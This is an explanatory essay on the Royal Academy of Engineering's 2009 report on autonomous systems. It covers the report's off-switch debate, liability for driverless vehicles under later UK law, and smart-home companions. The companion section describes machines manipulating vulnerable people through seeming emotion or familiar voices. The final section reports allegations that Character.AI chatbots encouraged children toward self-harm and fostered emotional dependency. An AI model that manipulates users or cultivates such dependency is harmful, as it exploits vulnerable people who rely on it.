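# The Royal Academy of Engineering's 2009 Report "Autonomous Systems: Social, Legal and Ethical Issues"

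## What kind of document is the report, and what did it mean by an autonomous system?

*Autonomous Systems: Social, Legal and Ethical Issues* is a report on machines that work without a human operator and learn as they go. The Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academy for engineering, published it in August 2009. Its fifteen numbered pages deal mainly with driverless road vehicles and with smart homes with artificial companions, meaning robots or programs that give their users company, care or conversation. Much of the text concerns who should be responsible if such a machine hurts someone, and who should decide beforehand whether it is safe enough to use.

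The Royal Academy of Engineering began in 1976 as the Fellowship of Engineering, when 130 engineers enrolled at Buckingham Palace. It has had a government grant since 1984 and its royal title since 1992, according to its own account, *The Academy's history*. It elects eminent engineers as Fellows and advises government, but is not a regulator. Around 2009, its policy studies covered privacy and surveillance, synthetic biology and the ethics of engineering.

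### One meeting, written up

The Academy's Engineering Ethics Working Group, fourteen people led by Richard Maudslay of the National Nuclear Laboratory, commissioned a roundtable meeting and a report on it. Natasha McCarthy prepared the text. McCarthy (2009), in a blog post of 13 September also titled *Autonomous Systems*, described producing the report from the presentations and discussions at a workshop. The report was published on or about 20 August, the date of The Register's *Scientists ponder rules and ethics of robo helpers* (2009), a technology-news story that described it as "released today".

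Fifteen people took part in the roundtable. Three came from defence: Lambert Dopping-Hepenstal of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, Mike Steeden of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and William Bardo of a defence research centre for autonomous systems. Ginny Clarke came from the Highways Agency, which then ran England's motorways and main roads, and Michael Wong came from IBM. Patrick Finley of Medimatron and Peter Gore of an institute for ageing and health in Newcastle represented medicine and ageing. Most of the rest were academic engineers and computer scientists, or Academy staff. Blay Whitby, a philosopher at the University of Sussex who works on the ethics of AI, gave one of the presentations. The Academy also credited two contributors who were not listed as participants, the consultant Chris Elliott and the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey.

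That list includes no insurers, car makers, or organisations of patients, older people or road users, which affects how far particular passages can be trusted. For example, the report states flatly that more autonomous vehicles would at present be "impossible to insure", but nobody from the insurance trade was there to confirm or correct this. When the Academy returned to the subject in 2020, the National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of 43 engineering bodies led by the Academy, consulted members of the public and regulators as well as engineers (Royal Academy of Engineering, *National Engineering Policy Centre identifies challenges for the development of autonomous systems*).

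McCarthy's introduction calls the 2009 text a report of a discussion, and it reads like one. The chapter on vehicles closes with a section headed "Recommended actions", which contains seven questions, three of them in a row at the end. Its only recommendation to a named body is that government should consider regulatory policy early, to avoid stalling a useful technology. The report records no vote and rarely attributes a view to a person. A given sentence might be the group's settled opinion, one engineer's remark, or McCarthy's transition between two remarks, so attributing an argument to the Academy is always something of a simplification.

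The closest thing to an instruction for engineers is in the report's appendix, which discusses the Statement of Ethical Principles. The Academy shares this code for the whole profession with the Engineering Council, the profession's regulator. The Academy picked out three duties as especially pressing for new technologies of this sort. Engineers should identify risks and quantify them where possible, and they should know what issues their work raises for society and listen to other people's hopes and worries. They should also promote public understanding of engineering's achievements and benefits. This last duty is slightly at odds with listening to people's worries, and the Academy gave no advice on what an engineer should do when an honest risk assessment would create bad publicity.

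The two bodies have since revised the code, which now explicitly mentions autonomous technologies. In 2009 the Academy had to extend a general code to cover them. Under the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of ethical principles for the engineering profession* (2026), engineers are to communicate "benefits, risks, uncertainties and trade-offs" together. Under a new fifth principle, on responsibility for the future, they are also to consider fully the risks of artificial intelligence and of technologies with autonomous or semi-autonomous capabilities. The Engineering Council (2026) attributed the addition to the speed of technological change.

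### The four grades of control

What counts as an autonomous machine in the first place? The Academy answered with a scale of four grades:

- controlled systems, such as an ordinary car, which a person operates wholly or in part
- supervised systems, such as a programmed lathe, which follow an operator's instructions
- automatic systems, such as a lift, which perform a fixed job with nobody operating them
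- autonomous systems, which adapt, learn and can make "decisions"

The inverted commas are the Academy's. It gave no example for the last grade. It said that the grades merge gradually, with "no fixed distinction" between them, and that human intervention decreases proportionally as systems move along the scale.

That last claim is wrong. The human does less with a lathe than with a car, and a lift has no operator at all. Since human intervention in running the lift is already at or near zero, reducing it further can't be what makes an automatic machine autonomous. The Academy added learning at the top of the scale. Learning and running without human intervention are separate properties, and a machine can have either one alone.

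A metro train at the highest grade of railway automation runs with no staff on board. It pulls away, keeps its distance from the train in front, stops at the platform and opens its doors, following the same rules on its ten-thousandth trip as on its first. The train is at the far end of a scale that measures autonomy by human intervention, but it learns no more than a lift does. The Academy classed such trains with lifts, and used the term "automatic trains" when comparing them with driverless roads. That comparison, however, was about the difficulty of regulating a network where one company owns the track and several others run the trains, which is a real problem but has nothing to do with learning.

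The report uses "autonomous" to mean roughly "learns" in its chapter on homes and roughly "no driver" in its chapter on roads. The Academy counted smart homes as autonomous because they learn, for example, when an occupant usually gets up. If she doesn't get up as usual, the home alerts someone, who decides whether to go round, so every important act is still left to a human being. On the roads, the Academy's "ultimate vision" was a highway that manages vehicles as one system in place of individual drivers. Nothing in the report's description of that highway requires it to learn.

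The distinction matters because the two properties cause different problems. If nobody is controlling a machine when it causes harm, there is no operator to hold responsible, while a machine that keeps learning after its release may no longer behave as it did when an inspector approved it. In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the UK government defined AI by the two characteristics separately. It argued that adaptivity makes a system's results hard to explain and that autonomy makes it hard to assign responsibility for them. Its definition also allowed for systems that developers train only once. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) likewise treat autonomy and adaptiveness as "different dimensions", with learning after release optional.

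British road law does not require an autonomous vehicle to learn. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. (The safety principles that go with this section were still a draft in September 2026, when the transport-technology body ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*.) A car can easily meet this definition with software that was trained in advance and no longer learns. On a strict reading of the 2009 scale, that car would be merely automatic, because the Academy had in mind technologies that "learn as they function". This classification is odd, since driverless cars were one of the report's two main subjects.

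The Academy's usage was common. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), an article on weapons and vehicles, describes a convention of reserving "autonomous" for machines with some ability to teach themselves, though it also says there is little agreement about the word. The Academy itself did not keep to this convention. Its later report, *Innovation in autonomous systems* (2015), classed aircraft autopilots and domestic washing machines as autonomous systems. Under that report's definition, a machine is autonomous if it chooses its next operation based on the result of the last one or on what it senses around it, so a washing machine can qualify without being able to learn.

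*Keeping the On/Off Switch*, a reply published on the website bioethics.ac.uk in September 2009, had made much the same complaint within weeks of the report. It argued that we have lived for years, mostly without noticing, with autonomous systems such as lifts, autopilots, heating thermostats and anti-lock brakes, so the Academy's opening questions looked "a little belated and redundant". The complaint is fair if autonomy means the absence of an operator, but much less fair if it means learning, because an ordinary thermostat does only what its designer set it up to do. The writer seems to have noticed the difference, and later in the piece described an autonomous system as one that can adapt and learn, which excludes an ordinary thermostat.

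### Two framing questions and five more

The Academy opened the report by asking whether autonomous systems really differ from other complex systems, and whether we should regard them as "robotic people", who could take the blame for a fault, or as machines, whose accidents are mechanical failures like any other. Nobody in the report argues for blaming a robot, and within a page the discussion turns to finding a responsible human somewhere in the chain behind the machine. Calling the systems machines doesn't settle who is responsible, though, because a machine that fails also has designers and owners.

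The other opening question, the fresher of the two, was about records. In 2009, road accidents, even fatal ones, got only a cursory investigation compared with air or rail accidents. Autonomous machines can keep a detailed log of what they do. The Academy asked what would happen if investigators could reliably assign blame for most of the crashes that insurers had been filing as accidental. It also asked how people would feel about a third party keeping a record of their movements around their own flat.

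The question about robotic people raises the fear that nobody will be to blame, while the one about records raises the possibility that there will be far more blame to assign. Both could happen together, because a log can show that a car braked half a second late, but somebody still has to make a rule to decide whether the designer, the owner or the firm that serviced the sensors should pay for that.

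After a few pages of this the Academy drew up five general questions for debate. In paraphrase:

- What follows when people give up choice and independence to a machine?
- When is an autonomous system good enough, and should it have to meet a higher standard than a system with a human operator? If so, how much higher?
- Can the law keep pace, and how could it change to fit the range of such systems?
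- By what criteria should anyone assign responsibility, or a share of it, when a system fails and does harm?
- Who will certify these systems, that is, formally approve them as safe enough to use?

The five questions differ in kind. Parliament can settle the one about certification by naming a body. Deciding what is "good enough" is harder, because it takes both measurement and a judgement about how much risk people will accept from a machine. The Academy suspected that the public compares autonomous systems with perfection rather than with the fallible systems they would replace. The question about giving up independence may have no general answer. None of the five mentions learning, which is strange because learning was supposed to distinguish the top grade.

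### Should there always be an off switch?

The list also omits the question of whether engineers should ever build a system that a human operator cannot shut down. That question drew the attention of outside readers. The Register quoted the passage on it at length, and the bioethics reply used it as its title.

The Academy did not settle whether autonomous systems should always allow a human to intervene. It began with the obvious view that they should, then gave reasons to doubt it. An operator using an override may be under stress, and people under stress panic and choose badly. Operators can also be wrong when they are calm, and they do not always mean well. An autonomous system might therefore sometimes deserve more trust than its operator. But the Academy also noted that autonomous systems will fail, as all technologies do, and that this bears on whether anyone should build one without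 a manual override.

The reasons are not equally good. Bad intent is a reason to restrict who can reach the switch, but the system can still have one. If the worry is a malicious passenger, the designers can put the switch in a control room.

Panic is a better reason, because the person best placed to notice a failure is often the one most likely to be frightened. How much it matters depends on figures the Academy did not have. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driverless vehicle fails dangerously once in 10,000 journeys, and that a passenger with a stop button prevents the accident half the time. The button then prevents one accident in 20,000 journeys. If passengers also press it needlessly once in 1,000 journeys, and one needless press in twenty causes an accident, the button causes as many accidents as it prevents. If the vehicle became ten times more reliable but passengers stayed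 as nervous as before, the button would cause ten accidents for every one it prevented.

So the case against an override gets stronger as the machine gets better, but somebody has to judge how good the machine is, usually from its record. A long clean record is good evidence for a machine that never changes, but weaker evidence for one that keeps learning, because that machine now differs slightly from the one that produced the record. The muddle in the four grades is a problem here because the metro train and the self-adjusting robot need different answers about an override, and the Academy asked the question of "autonomous systems" in general.

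The report also moved from shutting a machine down to overriding it in consecutive sentences, without separating the two. A lathe is safe once it stops, but a car stopped in the fast lane or a surgical robot stopped halfway through a cut is not. In those cases an off switch alone may be worse than nothing, and the operator needs a way to take over or a machine that can bring itself to a safe halt on command. The Academy did not say which of these it meant, or who should hold the control.

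*Keeping the On/Off Switch* reduces the whole subject to this choice, but doesn't make it either. It mentions the case for leaving things alone, citing the internet and the mobile phone as disruptive inventions that turned out well, and asks whether autonomous systems can have the same freedom. It also asks, as the Academy had not, whether the mere fact that a human can switch a system off makes the idea of an autonomous system useless. It ends by calling for a "robot ethics for us", a code for the people who deal with robots.

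Having an off switch does not seem to make a machine any less autonomous, because a machine that learns and chooses does so whether or not someone can switch it off. Similarly, under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car with a stop button still travels autonomously if nobody is controlling it or watching it, ready to step in.

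## Who did the report think should answer for harm, and how has British law answered since?

An off switch won't prevent every accident. The Royal Academy of Engineering devotes about two pages to its general argument about who should answer for the harm.

### Finding a responsible human

In 2009, the law required a human being to be responsible for any automated or autonomous system. With most machines that person is easy to identify, because somebody operates the machine or designed its fixed behaviour. But with a fully autonomous machine, the designer, manufacturer, programmer and user have all played a part, and the Academy found it unclear which of them should answer for an injury.

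Responsibility is harder to assign when a system can learn. The Academy gave the example of a surgical robot that has "genuinely learnt from past use". If the robot then fails, the Academy argued, nobody can attribute the failure to any one person. It asked whether this means nobody is responsible. According to the report, this uncertainty had already kept adaptive robots out of surgery, where the surgeon is usually responsible when a procedure goes wrong.

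If responsibility is unclear and there is no formal certification process, developers might struggle to get insurance. Motor insurance is compulsory, so an uninsurable vehicle can't go on the road. The Academy thought this would be a poor result if the machines failed less often than people do.

If no one person is responsible, it doesn't follow that no one is, because several firms can share responsibility for, say, a collapsed bridge. The insurance argument is also weaker than it looks, because insurers need to predict their payouts more than they need to know who was at fault. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, a chapter on English accident law, points out that motor insurers often settle claims by rough rules. Fault may not matter at all under "knock for knock" agreements, where each insurer pays for its own customer's damage. But insurers could not have had a claims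 record for driverless traffic in 2009.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had named a similar worry in his 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. He reasoned that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it, and have enough control over it, to foresee and prevent the harm. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets that condition. But a machine that changes its own rules as it runs may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, so blaming either would be unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm they do.

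For most of its argument, the Academy saw too many candidates for responsibility, whereas Matthias, whom it did not cite, saw none. Parliament can solve the Academy's problem by choosing a candidate in a statute, but that doesn't give the person chosen any more control over the machine.

The main reply to Matthias is that the law often makes people pay without finding them at fault. Morgan notes that early English motoring law did this for steam rollers and industrial traction engines, while the well-off owners of private cars were liable only if they were at fault. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, already in force when the Academy's roundtable met, does the same for producers of defective goods. The usual justification is that whoever puts a risky machine into use can bear the cost better than a passer-by can. Schaefer, in *Autonomous systems and the law*, applies the same thinking to autonomous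 agents, arguing that the person controlling them should not escape liability by using them. Somebody also decided to release the machine, even if nobody could predict how it would behave.

This deals well with compensation but less well with blame. A bereaved family may want to know who did wrong as well as who will pay, and criminal courts are rightly reluctant to punish people for harm they could not foresee or prevent.

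Product liability law also has a gap for machines that learn. Under the 1987 Act, the defect must have been present when the producer supplied the product. Morgan argues that the Act is therefore poorly suited to software updates and to anything a machine learns after its sale. A producer can also plead that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. So a surgical robot, the Academy's example, may not be "defective" in law if it learns to do something harmful in its third year of use.

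### Human drivers as the yardstick

The Academy wanted people to compare autonomous machines with the human-operated systems they would replace, not with perfection. The Independent Transport Commission's *Automated Cars* (2014) made the same argument, calling a demand for perfection "unreasonable and inadvisable".

The difficulty is that machines fail differently from humans. In The Independent's *Call for debate on robot ethics*, Chris Elliott, a contributor to the 2009 report, said that patients would mostly be better off with a robot surgeon that outperformed humans, though it could occasionally make a mistake too stupid for any human surgeon. A developer quoted in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) similarly expected machines to make far fewer mistakes than humans, but of a different kind.

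Suppose, with invented figures, that human lorry drivers kill 100 pedestrians a year and that driverless lorries would kill 60, including 20 whom any sober driver would have seen. The switch would save a net 40 lives a year, but 20 families could truthfully say that a human would have braked. That seems too weak a reason to keep human drivers, but it is a good reason to compensate those families without contesting their claims.

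Parliament set a stricter standard than the Academy's. Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must frame safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that their use makes British roads safer overall. Because the average includes tired, drunk and distracted drivers, a vehicle could be safer than the average driver and still fall short of this standard. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) describes the aim as being safer than the average human driver, which is a lower standard than the Act's.

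Measuring a vehicle against either standard is a separate problem. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee noted that operators base their safety claims on studies in American cities, and was not convinced that the results would apply to London's streets.

### The road system the Academy expected

The Academy expected automation to arrive in stages. Warning systems, which drivers could ignore, would come first, followed by driver assistance that acts on some of the warnings. "Cooperative" vehicles would then exchange information with one another and with the road's operator. The last stage would be the centrally managed highway. Convoys of heavy lorries, "controlled like aircraft", might arrive sooner than driverless cars.

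Government could build such a highway from the top down, but connected vehicles and a control system are each of limited use without the other. Alternatively, the market could lead. Drivers might buy collision-avoidance devices as eagerly as they had bought satnavs, and once most cars could communicate, government could impose common standards. The Academy reported that government had chosen to let the market lead. The report suggested that a common approach might begin with controlling speed.

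Most of the Academy's worries about roads came from the centralised version. It expected privately owned cars to be even harder to regulate than a railway divided among several companies. Owners of older cars might lose access to some routes unless new legislation dealt with their vehicles, and replacing the national fleet could take ten years. The vehicles would also record where people went and how they drove, probably alongside a system of road charging, which was already contentious.

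British law took a different approach. The 2024 Act lets ministers authorise a vehicle, or a type of vehicle, to drive itself in stated places and circumstances. No central controller is involved, and older cars can stay on the same roads. The Academy's list of stages does not include a self-contained vehicle that finds its own way through ordinary traffic. The omission is strange because the same chapter describes the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American competition in which driverless vehicles had completed long and complex courses.

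The railway comparison became much weaker as a result, but divided control is still a problem in London. Central government grants permits for driverless passenger services, but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants Transport for London to have sole power over these permits.

Vehicle data turned out to matter as evidence, as well as for privacy. Morgan points out that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 does not require a vehicle to record anything, so an insurer might be unable to show what the software did before a crash. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended storing records of collisions and of when self-driving switches on and off. The 2024 Act includes powers over collecting and sharing information, and rules to protect it.

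### "Ten years" and "30 per cent of trucks"

The well-known forecast about driverless lorries came from Will Stewart of the University of Southampton, a roundtable participant who spoke at the launch of the 2009 report. The report itself gives no date for them. Stewart expected the first fully automated vehicle to appear on roads shared with human drivers in ten years, and added, "I think in ten years 30 per cent of trucks could be machine operated." The fullest version of Stewart's words is in a blog post, *The Royal Engineering Society says* (2009), which copies a news story without naming it.

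Road Safety GB's *Driverless trucks by 2019* (21 August 2009) cites the Daily Mail as its source for the lorry story. The Mail's article appears to survive as a blog repost, *Driverless trucks and voice-activated pets could be commonplace by 2019* (2009), which includes the 30 per cent figure. Both pages say the Academy's report explains how lorries would steer using laser-radar, cameras and satnav, but the report contains no such explanation. The ten-year estimate was one speaker's guess, but The Independent attributed it to the Academy, and The Engineer's *Autonomous machines prompt debate* attributed it to the report's authors.

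The guess doesn't fit the report's figures. If the lorry fleet took the full ten years to replace, about a tenth of it would change each year. Reaching 30 per cent by 2019 would have required every new lorry from about 2016 to be driverless, three years before Stewart expected the first automated vehicle on ordinary roads.

Later forecasts still disagreed. The University of Southampton's *Could driverless vehicles prevent up to 95% of all traffic accidents?* (2016) put driverless vehicles at least 20 years away. *Driverless lorries within a decade* (2017), from CIHT, a professional body for highway engineers, reported an International Transport Forum prediction that such lorries could be a regular presence on many roads within ten years. By February 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons, the government had not published its list of vehicles that count as automated under the 2018 Act, so no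 British lorry yet counted as self-driving in law.

Stewart's guess about taxis has held up better. What appears to be the Mail's article describes robotic taxis as likely within 20 years, or by 2029. The London Assembly Transport Committee reported that several American and Chinese cities had fully driverless passenger services by October 2026, but no European city did. Uber and the self-driving company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. The drivers were still in the cars on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

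### One injured pedestrian under three sets of rules

Suppose a self-driving lorry in a town at night misclassifies a woman pushing a bicycle, hits her, and breaks her leg. In a similar case in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after it repeatedly misclassified her and its safety driver failed to step in.

Under the law of 2009, a pedestrian hit by a human driver would sue that driver for negligence, and the driver's insurer would pay. Courts hold even learners to the standard of an experienced motorist, and most cases settle before trial. If a driverless lorry hit her, she would have no driver to sue, and she could not sue the lorry because it is property and only a person can commit a civil wrong. She would have to prove that the haulier, the manufacturer or a programmer was careless, or that the lorry was defective under the 1987 Act. For either claim, expert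 evidence about the software could cost more than the damages for a broken leg. Morgan calls the result a "liability gap". The Academy was right that the old rules fitted badly, though much of the problem was how expensive it was to prove a claim.

Under the 2018 Act, the lorry's insurer pays her, and she doesn't have to prove fault. If the lorry is uninsured, the owner pays. Her compensation falls if she was partly to blame. If the haulier skipped an update it knew was critical to safety, the insurer must still pay her, but the policy may let the insurer recover the money from the haulier. The insurer can also claim against anyone else who is legally liable, such as the manufacturer. The Academy had asked whether insurers would accept the risk of autonomous vehicles, and Parliament put that risk on them.

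Morgan calls the Act a "sticking-plaster solution" because it gives the insurer no new grounds for suing anybody. The insurer only takes over the pedestrian's weak claims in negligence and product liability. It is a much stronger litigant than she is, since it can compare many crashes, pay for experts and pick its test cases. But if it keeps losing, a manufacturer with bad software will be hurt mainly by losing customers who are put off by higher premiums.

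Morgan also objects that the Act treats machines more harshly than people. The pedestrian gets compensation even if the software drove faultlessly, whereas the victim of a human driver must show fault. This discourages driverless vehicles even where they are as safe as human drivers, and it fits poorly with the Academy's wish for a fair comparison. The difference is smaller in practice because courts already expect so much of human drivers. Morgan suggests considering liability without fault for both, which would also be simpler for victims.

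The 2024 Act mainly covers safety and criminal responsibility. A user-in-charge, who sits in the cab and can take over but isn't driving, is generally immune from prosecution for how the lorry drives itself. If the lorry is designed to signal her to take over, it must give her time to do so and deal safely with a failure to respond. If the cab is empty, a licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

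The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, has general responsibility for ensuring that the lorry continues to drive safely and legally. After a traffic infraction, ministers can suspend the lorry's authorisation. The company can also face financial penalties, and giving false safety information or withholding it is an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. But if the company has been honest and careful and the self-driving lorry still hits the woman, probably nobody has committed a crime. This is Matthias's gap, and Parliament seems to have accepted it in exchange for prompt compensation and continuing supervision.

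The Act also creates inspectors to investigate incidents, so crashes involving driverless vehicles should get more than the cursory look the Academy complained of. The inspectors' purpose is to reduce future risk, not to assign blame.

### What would apply today

Parliament legislated on insurance as early as the Academy could have hoped. The 2018 Act came into force in 2021, before any approved vehicle was on the road. Certification has taken much longer. Simmons & Simmons expected most of the 2024 Act's working provisions to take effect in the second half of 2027.

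| The Academy's question | Answer in statute | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will insurers accept the risk? | The insurer pays, then may recover from others (2018 Act) | In force, but with no published vehicle list as of February |
| Who is responsible once a driver gives up control? | Immunity for the user-in-charge, duties for the authorised self-driving entity (2024 Act) | Expected in 2027 |
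| When is a system good enough? | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers (2024 Act) | Safety principles still in draft in September |
| Who certifies it? | The Secretary of State (2024 Act) | No authorisations until the principles take effect |
| Will anyone investigate crashes thoroughly? | Statutory inspectors (2024 Act) | Expected in 2027 |

Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the 2024 Act's permit scheme for automated passenger services is already in operation. It began on 15 May 2026 and allows driverless trials, but by early September no operator in London had completed even the scheme's first stage. Uber and Wayve used the older private hire licence, which requires a driver who is ready to intervene and legally responsible throughout the journey.

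A pedestrian hit by one of those taxis therefore has a claim against the driver, much as she would have had in 2009. The 2018 Act doesn't help her, because it applies only to vehicles that need no human monitoring. Morgan cites research suggesting that people watching a machine drive cannot always react as fast as people who are driving, and thinks it unjust to fault them for missing a standard that no human could meet. Of the Academy's four candidates, the user is liable for now, despite having no say in how the software works.

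Surgical robots have no comparable regime. They need approval as medical devices before they go on sale, but no statute makes an insurer pay an injured patient before liability is settled. The patient must still prove negligence or a defect. Elliott and Stewart warned in 2009, as Digital Health reported, that healthcare providers could end up in a "legal morass", and a robot that learns after its sale would still leave them in that position.

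Reforming product liability law might help. Morgan urged Parliament to revisit that law, and the Law Commission took on a review of the 1987 Act in 2025. If the law treated harmful behaviour learnt after sale as a defect, the patient would have a better claim against the manufacturer, and so would a motor insurer trying to recover what it had paid to the woman with the bicycle.

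## What did the report say about smart homes and artificial companions?

The people most at risk from smart homes and artificial companions are their users, many of whom are old, ill or confused, whereas a driverless lorry mainly endangers strangers.

### A mixed collection of machines

The report describes a smart home that tracks an older or ill person's movements and the food or medicine she takes from the fridge. The home raises an alarm if she falls and stays down, and it reorders groceries that run low. Telemedicine, a related technology, sends readings such as blood pressure to healthcare workers.

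The Academy listed artificial therapists, "social or even sexual companions", and robot babysitters as forms of artificial companionship. Japanese shopping centres had used robot babysitters to amuse children while their parents shopped. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, had approved an online counselling programme called Beat the Blues, which the Academy regarded as in effect an artificial therapist. The Academy also included Second Life, a virtual world where people meet through digital figures called avatars, and cognitive prostheses, devices then being developed to restore memory or other functions after brain injury or degeneration.

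Few of these examples clearly adapt and learn, as the Academy's definition of an autonomous system requires. The smart home does, but a blood-pressure monitor that sends its readings to a nurse needn't learn anything, and a fridge that reorders milk when the carton is empty is automatic in the same way as a lift. Beat the Blues responds to a user's answers, but a program can do that from a fixed script. Second Life fits the definition least well, because a person operates every avatar. The Academy argued that it was still autonomous "in so far as any society or community is", but a village would also meet that standard.

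People may come to depend on most of these machines. The Academy's worries follow from that dependence, and nearly all the worries would apply to a machine that never learns.

### Independence and loneliness

The Academy expected smart homes to give older people back some independence. They would feel less of a burden, could have their health checked without travelling, and would not lie on the floor for hours or days after a fall. But relatives, neighbours and health workers might visit less often once a machine was monitoring the occupants, who could end up lonely. On the other hand, a smart home might prevent loneliness by letting people stay in their own neighbourhoods.

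Which effect is larger depends on what the machine replaces. If a widow's daughter drives over three times a week, partly to make sure her mother hasn't fallen, she may come only on Sundays once sensors do the checking. But if the widow would otherwise have moved to a care home in another town, the same sensors let her stay near her neighbours.

The Academy asked whether an artificial companion would be any better or worse than a pet. A robot gives relatives a better excuse not to visit than a pet does, because it does several of their jobs, such as chatting, giving reminders about pills and calling for help. In *Keeping the On/Off Switch*, the bioethics reply, a busy relative decides that Nan will be fine without a visit because "she has her robot for companion".

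### Machines that seem to care

The Academy warned that "tricks" which make a machine seem to have emotions or intelligence can manipulate vulnerable people. Some may believe they are talking to another person, especially if the machine uses a familiar voice. A woman with dementia could easily make that mistake if she heard her late husband's voice telling her to take her tablets.

False belief and manipulation don't always occur together, though. The woman may come to no harm if the voice only reminds her to take her tablets. Someone else may know she is talking to a machine and still grow so attached to it that the company behind it can influence what she does. The Academy wrote mainly about false belief, as did the British research-council meeting that drew up a principle against deceptive robots in 2010. Attachment is probably the harder problem for a designer, because telling users that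 they are talking to a machine may correct the false belief without weakening the attachment.

Japanese care homes tried out Paro, a furry robot seal. Times Higher Education reported that the results were said to show that people can bond with machines. Kerstin Dautenhahn, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Hertfordshire, was wary of calling this a relationship, noting that people also have a "relationship" with their cars. A bond with a robot also doesn't show that a resident is any less lonely. To find out, researchers would need to compare residents who have the robot with similar residents who get an ordinary soft toy or an extra hour of a carer's time.

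### Consent and records

The Academy gave two reasons why consent is difficult for people with cognitive impairments. They may not understand what a technology is for, and they may feel unable to refuse a doctor or someone else who seems to be in authority. A clearer explanation could help them understand, but it doesn't help a patient who already understands and is afraid to say no. That patient needs to be asked by someone with no stake in the answer.

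The Academy added that most ethical codes for computer development assume knowledgeable users, and that even healthy people might not know what they were agreeing to, because science fiction had distorted their idea of robots. It did not discuss whether consent remains valid over time. Someone who agrees to a smart home at 75 may still live there at 85 without remembering that she agreed, and the system would by then hold ten years of records about her.

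The Academy complained that nobody had discussed the proper use of those records. It suggested that the person the data describe, the doctor, or the company that runs the system might control them, but did not choose among the three. It also feared that a single corporation might control the technology and not take ethics seriously. The doctor needs the blood-pressure readings and the company needs to know when a sensor fails, but neither needs to know that the occupant had a friend to stay. So it seems better to decide who may use which records, and for what, than to choose one owner. The Academy did not discuss what would happen to the records if the company went bankrupt.

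### Choices hidden in the code

The Academy was firmer that ethical issues should not be left to programmers, "either implicitly or explicitly". Implicit decisions are easy to miss. Suppose a home learns that its elderly occupant usually gets up at eight, and someone has to choose how long it waits before alerting her daughter. A twenty-minute wait gets her help sooner after a fall, but also reports every lie-in to her family. A three-hour wait respects her privacy, but might leave her on the bathroom floor until eleven. A programmer who chooses either number has decided how much privacy she should give up for safety, quite possibly without noticing.

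The Academy recommended asking older people what they want, including whether they would welcome monitoring or feel more abandoned, and whether some would prefer to give up their independence if it left them isolated. It warned against making assumptions about why people live alone, and thought attitudes might change as people who had used computers at work reached retirement.

This was good advice, though people often can't say how they would feel about a machine they have never lived with. A survey also produces an average, and the Academy noted that individuals would differ. The alarm's designers could let the occupant set the waiting time herself.

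### Closer than driverless vehicles, and less debated?

The Academy judged these technologies "far closer to the horizon" than driverless vehicles, but McCarthy wrote in the September blog post that deployment in both areas was likely to be imminent. The Academy was right, though partly because smart homes and patient monitoring were already on sale, as Digital Health reported at the time.

Companion software has spread much faster than physical robots. A later report on social care by UK-RAS, a British robotics research network, still called assistive robots for older and disabled people an emerging market, with forecast sales of 37,500 over three years. In *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom reported that two-thirds of adults use AI chatbots, and both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

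The Academy also claimed that these technologies had received very little debate. That was probably true of the public but less so of specialists. *Living with robots*, an academic chapter from about the same time, weighs the benefits of robot care for people with ageing brains against the ethical drawbacks, and the book it belongs to has a section on ethical and philosophical issues.

### Character.AI

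Character.AI is an American service where users create and publish chatbot characters for others to talk to. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that private lawsuits allege its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) objected that the design features encouraging emotional dependency remained, and that they also affect adults.

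The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It then tried to sell the platform and its users' conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the plan covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Children had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The sale would also include location data and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

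The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential. The bidder offered $10 million in cash under an agreement that did not require it to keep existing privacy protections. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the deal depended on a court order to move the chats without users' further consent. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and those users wrote as minors.

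The final terms were better. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and would keep the service running. Adults' accounts and chat histories would move with the platform, but under-18s' accounts and data would not. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

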